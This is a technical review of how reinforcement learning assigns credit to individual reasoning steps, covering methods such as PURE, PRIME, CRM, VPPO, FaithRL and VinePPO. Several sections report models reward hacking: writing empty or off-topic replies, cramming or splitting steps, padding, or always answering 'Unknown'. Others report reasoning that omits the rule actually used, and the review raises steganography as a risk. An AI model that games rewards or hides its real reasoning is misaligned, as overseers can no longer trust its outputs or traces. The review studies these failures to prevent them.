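Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, replaced sentences instead of deleting them. They used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they chose one right and one wrong trace. At each sentence *S*, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. From the second set they used only those in which the new sentence *T* had a different meaning:

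$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid T \text{ differs from } S)\;\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big]$$

*D*ₖₗ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of continuations give the same distribution of answers and grows as the distributions become more different. Unlike step gain, it can be as high for a sentence that makes a correct answer less likely as for one that makes it more likely.

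Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work scored higher than those that stated facts or did calculations. But in an older test, where the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately, calculations changed the answer most.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Its expected accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, when it began converting the number to decimal instead. The forced-answer test did not detect this change because the model had chosen a better method but hadn't yet carried it out.

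Twenty traces from one model are a small sample, and the pattern may not hold outside mathematics. In a five-day student project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the method to 18 ambiguous, invented court cases and found that the important sentences mostly recalled facts of the case. A reviewer therefore can't assume that plans matter and facts don't. The students also noticed little overlap between the sentences that were important under different measures, but they had used different models for different measures.

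### Why the measures disagree about one step

The stronger model from the earlier example solves the pen problem 99% of the time from the question alone, and it writes the line 12 × 3 = 36.

| Measure | Test | Likely result for the multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Judged relevance | Ask whether the solution uses the line | Essential, because the subtraction starts from 36 |
| Removal | Delete the line, keep the rest and ask for the answer | Unimportant, because 36 − 6 = 30 is still there |
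| Forced answer | Ask for an immediate answer before and after the line | Important if the model can't do both operations in its head |
| Step gain | Sample continuations before and after the line | Almost zero, because the model nearly always succeeds |
| Resampling | Continue from a sentence with a different meaning | High if the new sentence is an error, low if the model multiplies later |

None of these results is a mistake. Du and colleagues make the same point about logical expressions, where a step can be necessary to the argument and still have no gain because the model would almost always have produced it. Resampling is also unreliable in such cases because the model rarely writes anything different.

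The model may also redo the multiplication. If the replacement sentence is "First find the price before the discount", the model will probably write 12 × 3 = 36 on the next line. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how reasoning models often regenerate an idea after an edit removes it. It proposes a measure that compares the answers only when the idea is absent from the whole trace.

A trainer should use step gain to assign credit to steps and a removal test to decide which steps to delete, because the text left after a deletion has to support the answer. But a removal test doesn't show that the model had any reason to skip the deleted step. In the search for a factor of 221, the failed attempt at 7 would pass the test because 13 × 17 = 221 still gives the answer without it. Nikankin and colleagues' check that the remaining text is plausible only partly guards against this problem.

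### Vestigial reasoning

A step can also lose its importance during training. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a LessWrong post, argues that reasoning models keep writing text that once accompanied reward even if their answers no longer depend on it.

Its main evidence is a model that Andy Arditi and collaborators trained to approve or reject loan applications. The reward followed a simple hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. The model learned the rule, but its written reasoning often left the rule out and discussed other parts of the application instead. For the post, Arditi tested whether the trained model still needed this reasoning by forcing it to give its recommendation first.

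| Condition | Recommendations that followed the trained rule |
|---|---|
| Reasoning first | 99.5% |
| Immediate answer, original prompt | 73.6% |
| Immediate answer, prompt asking only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

The post's author concludes that the model can do most of the reasoning internally, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. The higher score with the adapted prompt fits that explanation. But if half of the applications deserved approval, guessing would score 50%, and the immediate answers would keep only 48% to 63% of the model's advantage over guessing. The written reasoning may therefore have helped with some applications. For instance, the author notes that a model could write an indicator of nationality into its reasoning and read it back when answering. Testing this would require editing the written reasoning while keeping the format the same.

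The proposed explanation is that early in training, when the model happens to approve a Canadian, the rollout is rewarded and the update reinforces everything in it, including irrelevant remarks. If the model later learns to apply the rule without writing it down, the reward no longer depends on the written reasoning, so the average update neither strengthens nor removes that reasoning.

Results from other hidden rules support this account. A base model that discusses an applicant's income will usually favor a high one. If the rule is to approve applicants with a positive net income, discussing income correlates with reward and becomes more common. If the rule is to approve those with a negative net income, discussing it leads to wrong decisions and becomes rarer, even as the model learns the rule.

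A commenter doubted that vestigial reasoning would survive training with a strong length penalty, at least if the reward otherwise depended only on the outcome and the test inputs resembled the training inputs. Useless tokens would lower the reward, so training should mostly eliminate them. The author agreed that a length penalty would probably fix the problem, but warned that it could encourage steganography, in which the model hides information in innocent-looking text to fit more reasoning into fewer tokens. Paraphrasing each sentence during training might prevent that. In the loan task, a length penalty would also probably lead the model to write no reasoning at all. The author thinks vestigial text is still worth having because it gives unreliable but possibly useful evidence of how the model used to think.

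Another commenter asked about problems too hard to solve without writing. The author expects a partial version in those cases, where a model that could handle five lines of a proof at once still writes out all five. Neither side had experiments on these points.

### Rewarding reasoning that the answer depends on

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how outcome rewards affect this kind of dependence across many tasks. Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the trace after each token and forces the model to answer:

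$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

*T* is the number of tokens in the trace, and *p*ₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first *k* tokens. Each Bernoulli distribution has two outcomes: the model gives that answer or it doesn't. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the two probabilities are equal. If the final answer already has a probability near 1 before the model starts reasoning, CIR is close to zero.

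Their other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace makes sense by itself. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and have a verifier, GPT-4o mini, work out the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient, since a trace can pass with steps missing.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and an outcome reward on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and algorithmic problems. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On one logic puzzle, another model, Llama 3.2-3B, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its prompt.

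A model can have a low CIR even if it did not decide before reasoning. If the first tenth of a trace determines the answer and the rest is padding, most of the cuts change nothing and the average is low. But Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, these models were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than the models trained to reason. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that the reasoning text did little to help the models on the low-scoring tasks.

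Outcome training sometimes raised CIR and SR instead of lowering them. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%. Across the Reasoning Gym tasks, the two measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Outcome rewards seem to preserve useful reasoning when success depends on it.

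The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by a stronger model, o3-mini, before training it with the outcome reward. They tested this on eight tasks where CIR and SR had both been near zero. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without fine-tuning, and SR reached about 0.65. The larger sets of examples also raised final accuracy, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

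The other remedy added CIR or SR to the outcome reward, with no expert examples. Either addition raised both measures, while final accuracy stayed close to that of outcome training alone. In extra runs with the CIR reward, accuracy rose more slowly at first than with outcome training alone but ended at the same level. The added rewards didn't reliably help on tasks where the model started with almost no correct answers, which makes sense because these rewards contain no information about how to solve the task.

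A model could raise SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, so the researchers removed paraphrases of the question from the traces and rescored them. The gains remained. The traces contained more concrete steps and calculations but less varied wording. The SR result is less certain than the CIR result because the cost of the verifier kept the researchers from repeating the SR runs with other random seeds.

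A strong CIR reward could discourage verification, which sometimes catches mistakes. If a model solves a problem and then checks its work, cutting the trace during the check hardly changes the answer, so the check lowers the average. Both additions also score the whole rollout, so they don't separate its useful steps from its useless ones.

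## Training experiments that reward steps judged correct

Process reward models score each step separately, unlike the CIR and SR rewards. Most score correctness, which is easier to judge than importance. For example, a person can confirm that 12 × 3 = 36 without sampling continuations.

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on the reasoning process with feedback on the outcome. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people mark individual steps as correct or incorrect to create the PRM800K training set. *Math-Shepherd*, also from 2023, replaced the human labels with automatic ones based on sampled continuations. These labels estimate a step's value, not whether the step is correct. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) estimated that labeling steps by sampling takes about ten times as many rollouts as labeling outcomes.

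### Selecting answers and training on scores

A process reward model can help without further training of the model that writes the solutions. That model writes many solutions to a problem, the process reward model scores their steps, and the developer keeps the solution whose lowest step score is highest. Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used a close variant of this rule to choose among 1,024 solutions to each problem in the MATH benchmark. The chosen solution was correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt.

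Training on the same scores is riskier than using them to select solutions. Selection doesn't change the model that writes the solutions, so a scoring error matters only if an ordinary solution triggers it. Training makes the model produce more of any text that the process reward model overrates. DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts.

### Adding up step scores

A step's credit is usually its own score plus all later scores. PURE, the method Cheng and colleagues propose, uses the lowest of these scores instead. Suppose a process reward model gives the three steps of one solution 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and gives every step of another solution 0.6. The first solution probably ends with a mistake, and PURE gives each of its steps a credit of 0.1, compared with 0.6 for each step of the second.

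| Step scores | Credit per step, summed | Credit per step, PURE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.9, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 |

The first solution, which contains the likely mistake, has the higher sum, 1.9 to 1.8. Sums also grow with the number of steps, so adding another step scored 0.9 would raise its total to 2.8 without correcting anything.

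If the lowest of a solution's *n* scores is at step *w*, PURE's credit for step *t* is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

The steps that led to the worst step share its score, and the steps after it get nothing. In practice, PURE reweights the scores so that low ones dominate, then sums them as before:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

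The experiments used *T* = 0.1. At that value, almost all the weight in the first solution falls on the score of 0.1. In the second, the three scores tie, so each gets a third of the weight and contributes 0.2. The second solution's total is now higher by 0.5.

One of the paper's training examples shows how summing step rewards causes reward hacking. A model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking about rotating a complex number, then six solution steps that included mistakes. The process reward model gave reasonable scores, which were high for the thinking and negative for the mistakes. Under the sum rule, the thinking steps got credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps got negative credit. A model that learns from many such rollouts writes the thinking and leaves out the solution. Under PURE, all nine steps got negative credit, with the largest penalty at the first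 mistake.

### What happened when PURE trained models

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged about 30% on the benchmarks, well below the 39.5% it had before training. Adding an outcome reward on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent this. Runs with PURE stayed stable for over 200 steps and did much better:

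| Reward in training, 7-billion-parameter mathematics model | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5 | 37.5 |
| Outcome only | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| PURE only | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| PURE, plus outcome on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

The combined reward's advantage on this model comes mostly from AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 problems, where it scored 82.5% and the other two rewards each scored 60%. The researchers also reported the best checkpoint of each run, which tends to favor lucky results. However, the combined reward also beat outcome rewards by about 3 to 4 points on the other two models, so some of the gain is probably real. PURE's clearer benefit is speed, since it reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps.

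PURE delayed reward hacking, but every run that used only the process reward model eventually failed this way. In the run on the mathematics model, this happened at step 270, when process rewards kept rising while correct answers became rare. The model had learned to write replies such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it scored a harmless opening with no information about whether a solution would follow. PURE may even encourage such replies, because each added step is another chance of a low score, which an empty reply avoids.

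A different failure occurred in a variant where the trainer subtracted a baseline, the average reward per step, from each step's reward. Suppose the average is 0.2 and two solutions each have a total reward of 0.6. After the subtraction, a one-step solution has 0.4 left and a three-step solution has 0. The model learned to put the whole solution into one long step, which left the process reward model with no separate steps to score. Applying the baseline per token fixed this.

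Models could exploit the reward even when their answers were checked. In a run with outcome rewards and doubled process rewards, the model began writing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. The researchers then tried giving such solutions no reward, but the model began repeating itself in ways their detector missed.

### Learning step rewards from outcomes

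PURE keeps its process reward model fixed while the language model trains, so the reward model increasingly has to score text unlike anything in its own training data. Updating it would normally require new step labels for every batch. PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues, avoids the need for step labels by learning step rewards from outcome labels alone.

PRIME begins with two copies of the starting model. One stays fixed as a reference. The other becomes the process reward model, and the reward for each token is

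$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here π_φ is the updated copy's probability for the token, and β is a constant, 0.05 in the experiments. If the updated copy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. After each batch, the trainer adjusts the updated copy so that these rewards add up to a high total for correct rollouts and a low total for wrong ones. PRIME then combines the token rewards with the ordinary outcome reward.

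This can combine evidence from many problems, but it doesn't create information about individual steps, because the labels are the same ones that uniform credit uses. If a certain kind of algebra slip usually precedes a wrong answer, the process reward model can learn to penalize it wherever it occurs. It could also learn to reward the phrase "the key insight" if that phrase is more common in correct solutions. Human-like judgments of correctness may not be necessary, though. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, the 2024 paper that introduced this type of reward model, adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels brought no further improvement.

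PRIME raised a model's average score on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks from 28.8% to 41.0% in 240 training steps, compared with 36.9% for outcome rewards alone. It matched the outcome-only run's training reward in 40% of the steps. Updating the process reward model during training was important, and initializing it as a copy of the starting model worked better than using one trained beforehand on extra rollouts.

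### Rewards that multiply into a chance of success

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, tie step rewards to the outcome more explicitly. Their Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) estimates *h*(*t*), the chance that step *t* takes the solution into a state from which it can no longer reach the right answer, given that it had not entered one before. The chance that a solution of *n* steps succeeds is then the product of the chances that each step avoids this:

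$$S(n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1-h(t)\big), \qquad r_t = \log\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the step rewards add up to the log of the estimated chance of success. If the scores from the earlier example were the values of 1 − *h*(*t*), the solution with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would have an estimated success chance of 0.081, and the one with three scores of 0.6 would have 0.216. CRM therefore ranks the second solution higher, as PURE does. Every step also affects CRM's result, whereas a second weak step would have no effect under PURE's exact rule.

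CRM and PRIME both sum their step rewards, the rule under which training collapsed in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. But the totals in CRM and PRIME estimate whether the answer will be right, which a sum of correctness scores does not. Each CRM reward is the logarithm of a probability, so it is at most zero and extra steps never raise the total.

Zhang and colleagues derive the rewards from potential-based shaping, a technique that adds rewards for progress without changing which policy is best. That guarantee applies when the extra rewards are added to a true objective. In the runs without an outcome reward, the total reward is the reward model's estimate, so the model being trained could still exploit errors in that estimate. As in PURE, an empty reply would have no steps that could lose reward.

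The researchers tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with and without outcome rewards. They included two other process reward models, a standard one that classifies each step and PQM, which learns to rank steps against each other.

| Rewards in training | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Standard process reward model only | 36.9 |
| PQM only | 36.6 |
| PURE only | 42.2 |
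| CRM only | 48.5 |
| Outcome only | 43.7 |
| PRIME, including outcome | 44.5 |
| PURE and outcome | 46.7 |
| CRM and outcome | 49.7 |

With the standard process reward model and with PQM, rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell. Outputs kept getting longer, and a measure of repeated phrases approached its maximum. CRM showed neither problem, and used alone it beat outcome rewards. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a process reward can work without checked answers, but it comes from the group that designed CRM, and two of the benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 problems each. On AIME 2024, adding outcome rewards lowered CRM's score from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three problems.

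The CRM-trained model also used more phrases like "rethink" and "let's check" as its accuracy improved, which the researchers interpret as more self-reflection. But counting phrases can't distinguish useful checks from the performative ones Dietz's commenter expected, so a removal test would be better evidence.

CRM depends heavily on labels that locate the first mistake. Without them, its accuracy at selecting solutions on MATH-500 fell from 47.0% with 8 candidates to 38.2% with 128, because the larger sets contained more wrong solutions that the reward model overrated. With all the labels, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6% over the same increase in candidates.

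### Crediting the steps before the first mistake

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use only the location of the first mistake. They argue that step scores are hard to interpret, while the question of which step is the first wrong one has a definite answer that benchmarks can test.

In a sample of 3,000 failed rollouts, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and the correct part made up 34% of the reasoning on average. The researchers also sampled 32 attempts at each of 30 competition problems. For eight problems on which every attempt failed, continuing from the correct part of a failed attempt sometimes gave the right answer. The correct parts may not explain these successes, because each one got 32 continuations. A problem could therefore receive up to 1,024 new attempts, and some of that many attempts from scratch might also have succeeded.

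Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), gives every token in a correct rollout a reward of 1. In a wrong rollout, tokens before the first mistake get 0.5 and the rest get 0. VPPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each token's reward. In the pen problem, suppose two of four rollouts are correct and the other two go wrong at the subtraction, halfway through their tokens. Their average rewards are 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, so the group average is 0.625.

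| Part of the rollout | Uniform credit | VPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rollout | +0.5 | +0.375 |
| Wrong rollout, before the mistake | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| Wrong rollout, from the mistake onwards | −0.5 | −0.625 |

The correct multiplication now loses much less credit when the rollout fails. For an instruction-tuned model, the researchers also set any negative credit before the mistake to zero. If all four rollouts failed in this way, uniform credit would be zero everywhere, while VPPO would give +0.25 before the mistake and −0.25 after it, so the model can learn from problems it never solves. For an idealized problem with *H* steps and few correct paths, the researchers prove that the number of samples needed grows roughly like 2ᴴ/*H* with outcome rewards and roughly in proportion to *H* with VPPO's reward.

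VPPO does not judge usefulness. The pencil remark is true, so it gets the same credit as the multiplication next to it.

The first version of VPPO also led to reward hacking. The model had to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and it learned to split a large step that contained a mistake into many small ones. More of its text then came before the first wrong step and earned credit. The researchers responded by withholding credit from the last part of the correct text, a stretch as long as the question. The number of steps fell substantially and accuracy improved, but the researchers acknowledge that the fix is makeshift.

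| Average of eight mathematics benchmarks | Qwen3-4B base | Qwen3-8B base | Qwen3-4B instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| Outcome plus average step score | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| Partial reward for the share of correct steps | 32.4 | 35.0 | 43.1 |
| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

VPPO scored 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than GRPO and took only about 10% more time per training step. The method in the second row added the average step score to the outcome reward, and all three models did worse than with outcome rewards alone, even though every problem had a checked answer. This method reduced the step scores to a single number for the whole rollout, so correct and incorrect steps still got the same credit. The method in the third row has the same weakness and beat GRPO on only one model.

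### Rewarding sentences that the source supports

Outside mathematics, a trainer may need to check steps against a text. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* covers small models that answer questions about a passage, and it defines a sentence as faithful if the passage supports it. This differs from Dietz's definition, because a model could write only supported sentences and still leave out how it reached its answer.

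In one of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, outcome rewards made the answers more faithful to the passage but the reasoning less so. In two small Qwen3 models, even the answers became less faithful. FaithRL therefore uses a checking model to judge whether each sentence is supported. If the final answer is wrong, every token gets −1. If the answer is right, supported sentences get +1 and unsupported ones get −1.

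To stop the models from padding their reasoning with supported but empty sentences, the researchers added an information-gain penalty. It treats a sentence as redundant if its meaning is nearly identical to that of an earlier one. Each further repetition of the same sentence lowers the reward by another 0.2, until it reaches zero. The penalty catches restatements but would miss the pencil remark, which is new but useless information.

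When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, FaithRL also cuts the reasoning there and has the model generate a new continuation from the supported part. The two rollouts share the text before the cut, so the difference in their rewards applies to the text after it. If the original gets −1 and the new version gets +1, the shared part's average reward is zero.

| 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Faithful answers, % | Answer accuracy (F1) |
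|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.2 | 44.9 |
| Outcome reward only | 77.3 | 38.7 |
| FaithRL | 79.8 | 62.3 |
| FaithRL without the information-gain penalty | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| FaithRL without a penalty on repeated phrases | 74.1 | 54.7 |
| FaithRL without resampling | 67.2 | 54.3 |

The information-gain penalty contributed little here, perhaps because the separate penalty on repeated phrases already removed the worst padding. Resampling mattered far more, because without it the sentence rewards improved accuracy but left answers about as unfaithful as before training.

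The full method did improve the reasoning itself. According to a separate judge, the share of unsupported sentences in traces with correct answers fell from 21% to 7.5%. Another small model, a reasoning model, generated about an eighth as many tokens under FaithRL as under GRPO.

### Supplying correct steps

All these methods need the model to produce at least some steps worth rewarding. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) studies problems for which small models hardly ever produced a complete correct derivation. Each problem lists relations between the prices of dishes, and the model has to find one price. Half of the problems leave out a necessary relation, so the right answer is "Unknown".

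GRPO with outcome rewards taught all three models to answer "Unknown" every time, which scored exactly 50%. On solvable problems, all the rollouts failed, so the advantages were zero, while on unsolvable ones "Unknown" earned a reward.

The researchers' method, ANCHOR, adds a correct reference solution to each group of five sampled rollouts. If the reference gets a reward of 1 and the rollouts get 0, the reference's advantage is about +2.24 and each rollout's is about −0.45. The trainer treats the reference as if the model had sampled it, which departs from the theory in the same way as training on an edited trace. The references also keep the dead ends, covering all the other relations before the ones that lead to the answer, so they avoid the false shortcuts that Dietz's bridging sentences can create.

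ANCHOR raised accuracy on the price problems to 99% for the highest-scoring model, but only to 66% and 61% for the other two. Training on easier problems first reached 94%, 50% and 97% on the same three models, beating ANCHOR only on the third. On a second set of problems, which involved logical implications, training on easier problems first beat ANCHOR on all three models. When a developer can generate reference solutions automatically, they can therefore replace step scores, but training on easier problems first may work as well.

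### How the successful rewards differed from the failures

The models found a different exploit for almost every way of assigning step credit:

| Source of step credit | What the model learned to do | Change that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of step scores | Think without solving | Use the lowest score |
| Scores minus a per-step average | Write one enormous step | Use a per-token baseline |
| Lowest step score | Write empty or irrelevant replies | Add outcome rewards |
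| Standard or ranked step scores | Repeat itself at length | Estimate the chance of success |
| Credit up to the first mistake | Split steps | Leave the last part without credit |
| Support from a source text | Add redundant sentences | Penalize repetition |

In each case, the model could earn more reward by changing how many steps it wrote, or which kind, without solving more problems. A more accurate scorer would not fix all of these cases, because a true but redundant step would still count as correct.

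Most successful runs used checked answers, but some runs that summed or averaged step scores failed even with them, and CRM did well without them. The successful methods tied step credit more closely to solving the problem. PRIME and CRM train their step rewards to predict the outcome, and VPPO always gives the steps of a failed rollout less reward than those of a successful one. PURE lacks this connection, which may be why it needed outcome rewards to remain stable.

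Locating mistakes also seems to be more useful than grading good steps. VPPO and CRM both depend on the first mistake, and FaithRL's most valuable component restarts the reasoning there. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that critics could identify consequential steps in wrong responses but hardly at all in correct ones. VPPO gives every step of a successful rollout the same credit, so its gains come entirely from treating failures more precisely. Those gains don't support masking steps in successful rollouts, which Dietz's first approach would require.

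## Training experiments that credit steps by their effect on the answer

A trainer can also credit a step for making the right answer more likely, rather than for being correct. VinePPO measures this effect by sampling continuations, and three methods that use less compute estimate it from the model's own probabilities.

### Sampling continuations from every step

VinePPO, by Kazemnejad and colleagues, uses the step gain as the advantage. By default, the model writes nine continuations from the end of each step. VinePPO uses these only to estimate values and does not train the model on them.

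In one of the paper's examples, the model has to find *a*/*b* when (2 − 7*i*)(*a* + *bi*) is purely imaginary. Its chance of success is 40% from the question alone and still 40% after it writes that it will expand the left-hand side. The chance rises to 100% once it has written the expansion, so that step gets +0.6 and the other four steps get 0.

VinePPO works partly as a credit mask, because steps with an advantage of zero do not contribute to the update. It measures each step's advantage instead of relying on a judge's opinion. It can also penalize a harmful step in a successful rollout and reward a helpful step in a failed one.

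The researchers compared these estimates with those of PPO's value network, taking each step's true value from 256 continuations. For a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark, the network's average error was 0.11 and VinePPO's was 0.03. For most of training, the network picked the best of five sampled next steps about as often as chance would. Its estimates also got worse towards the end of a solution, while VinePPO's got better. The network still explained 70–90% of the variance in values, a standard measure of how well it is trained. It could probably do that by recognizing easy and hard problems, without being able to tell good steps from bad ones.

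The training experiments used RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, two mathematics models that the researchers had first fine-tuned on example solutions. GSM8K contains grade-school problems and MATH contains competition problems.

| Test accuracy, % | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3 | 44.6 | 50.1 | 53.4 |
| 1.1B, MATH | 15.5 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 23.0 |
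| 7B, GSM8K | 69.6 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| 7B, MATH | 32.8 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 46.0 |

VinePPO beat PPO by 1.2 to 4.9 points and GRPO by more. The paper attributes the gain over PPO entirely to better value estimates, but the two methods also seem to use those estimates differently. VinePPO subtracts each estimate from the next, while PPO worked best with a setting that subtracts its value network's estimate from the final reward. In that setting the network is only a baseline, so its errors make the updates noisier without changing their average direction.

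Every method trained on 64 rollouts per problem, not counting VinePPO's extra continuations. On MATH, a VinePPO training step took 380 seconds with the small model and 583 with the large one, compared with 80 and 312 for PPO. Even so, on the same hardware, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time PPO took with the small model and two thirds with the large one. Reducing the continuations to three lowered the small model's accuracy on MATH from 23.0% to 21.2%, and reducing them to one lowered it to 19.9%, which was still higher than PPO's.

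These solutions were at most 1,024 tokens long, and sampling takes far more compute on long traces. Ielanskyi and colleagues used about 80 GPU-hours to sample 20 continuations from each of up to 40 points in one trace for each of 500 MATH problems. Cutting the continuations short would save compute, but they found that it also loses many that would have ended in a correct answer, so the estimated values are too low.

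A model trained with VinePPO should learn to prefer steps that work better than the ones it would usually write. Kazemnejad and colleagues expected this to generalize better than fitting whole solutions, and VinePPO models did score higher on the test problems at the same accuracy on the training problems. As with a credit mask, we have no reason to expect shorter reasoning.

### Crediting record gains in likelihood

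Sampling is expensive because the model has to write new text. It is much cheaper to append the known answer to the unfinished reasoning and read off how likely the model finds it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, do this after every step. Their measure is the average log-likelihood per token of the reference answer *y*\*, given the question *x* and the first *k* steps:

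$$\ell_k = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(y^*_t \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_k, y^*_{<t}\big)$$

Their method, Marginal Information Gain (MIG), credits a step only if it lifts this likelihood above its highest earlier level:

$$g_k = \max\big(0,\; \ell_k - \max_{j<k}\ell_j\big)$$

Suppose the model solves the pen problem in four steps, with these log-likelihoods for the answer 30:

| Point in the rollout | Log-likelihood | Best so far | Credit under MIG | Credit if every rise counted |
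|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | −2.0 | −2.0 | | |
| 12 × 3 = 36 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pencil remark | −1.5 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| "The pens come to 36 dollars" | −1.3 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 36 − 6 = 30 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Total | | | 1.9 | 2.2 |

If every rise counted, the model could earn extra credit by lowering the answer's log-likelihood and then raising it again. Under MIG, the total is the highest log-likelihood reached minus the starting one, here −0.1 − (−2.0) = 1.9. A log-likelihood can't exceed zero, so no solution to this problem could earn more than 2.0, however many steps it had. This limits the padding that summed step scores encouraged. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer traces still have more chances to reach a new high by luck.

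The rule doesn't count falls or recoveries in the log-likelihood. If the model then added the discount after all and the log-likelihood dropped to −3, the total would still be 1.9. MIG therefore needs an outcome reward to make the model finish correctly.

Despite its name, the default method compares the totals of eight rollouts and gives every reasoning token in a rollout the same advantage. The pencil remark therefore gets the same credit as the multiplication. All eight rollouts start from the same likelihood, so on text problems the method in effect rewards whichever one reaches the highest likelihood. A variant that credited individual steps averaged 64.4% on four text benchmarks, compared with 64.9% for the matching version that didn't. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference means little, but it gives no sign that step-level credit helped.

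The full method also includes an outcome reward, a format reward and a small term that trains the model to imitate its own correct rollouts. On problems with images, a further factor reduces the reward if the model assigns the answer the same probability when the image is blank.

| Training of 3-billion-parameter models | Average, text | Average, images and text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 50.5 |
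| Outcome reward | 63.9 | 54.2 |
| MIG without outcome reward | 63.0 | 52.1 |
| MIG and outcome reward | 64.9 | 53.0 |
| MIG, outcome reward and imitation | 65.1 | 59.0 |

On text, adding MIG to outcome training raised scores by about a point, but MIG could not replace outcome training. On images, MIG did worse than outcome training until the researchers added the imitation term, so the gain on images can't be credited to MIG alone. With 7-billion-parameter models, the full method beat outcome rewards by 2.7 points on text and 1.8 on images. The researchers also trained 3-billion-parameter models separately on eight datasets, where the full method beat GRPO by 2.2 to 11 points. These comparisons don't separate MIG's effect from the imitation term's.

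Compute was close to matched. In a timing test on text, reading off the likelihoods made training only 7% slower.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the likelihood reflects a step's value. From each of 225 points in solutions to GSM8K problems, they sampled 32 continuations, and they found a rank correlation of 0.62 between the likelihood and the share that succeeded. Some of the correlation may come from easy problems having high values throughout, and it does not measure how accurate the gain from a single step is.

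In the paper's two side-by-side comparisons, the model trained with the full method wrote solutions of 20 and 19 steps, while the GRPO model's had 7 and 5. On one problem, the extra steps finished a two-part calculation that the GRPO model left half finished. On the other, they introduced a sign error. Two selected examples can't establish a trend, but longer solutions would be consistent with the incentive to keep trying for a new record.

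### Masking one span at a time

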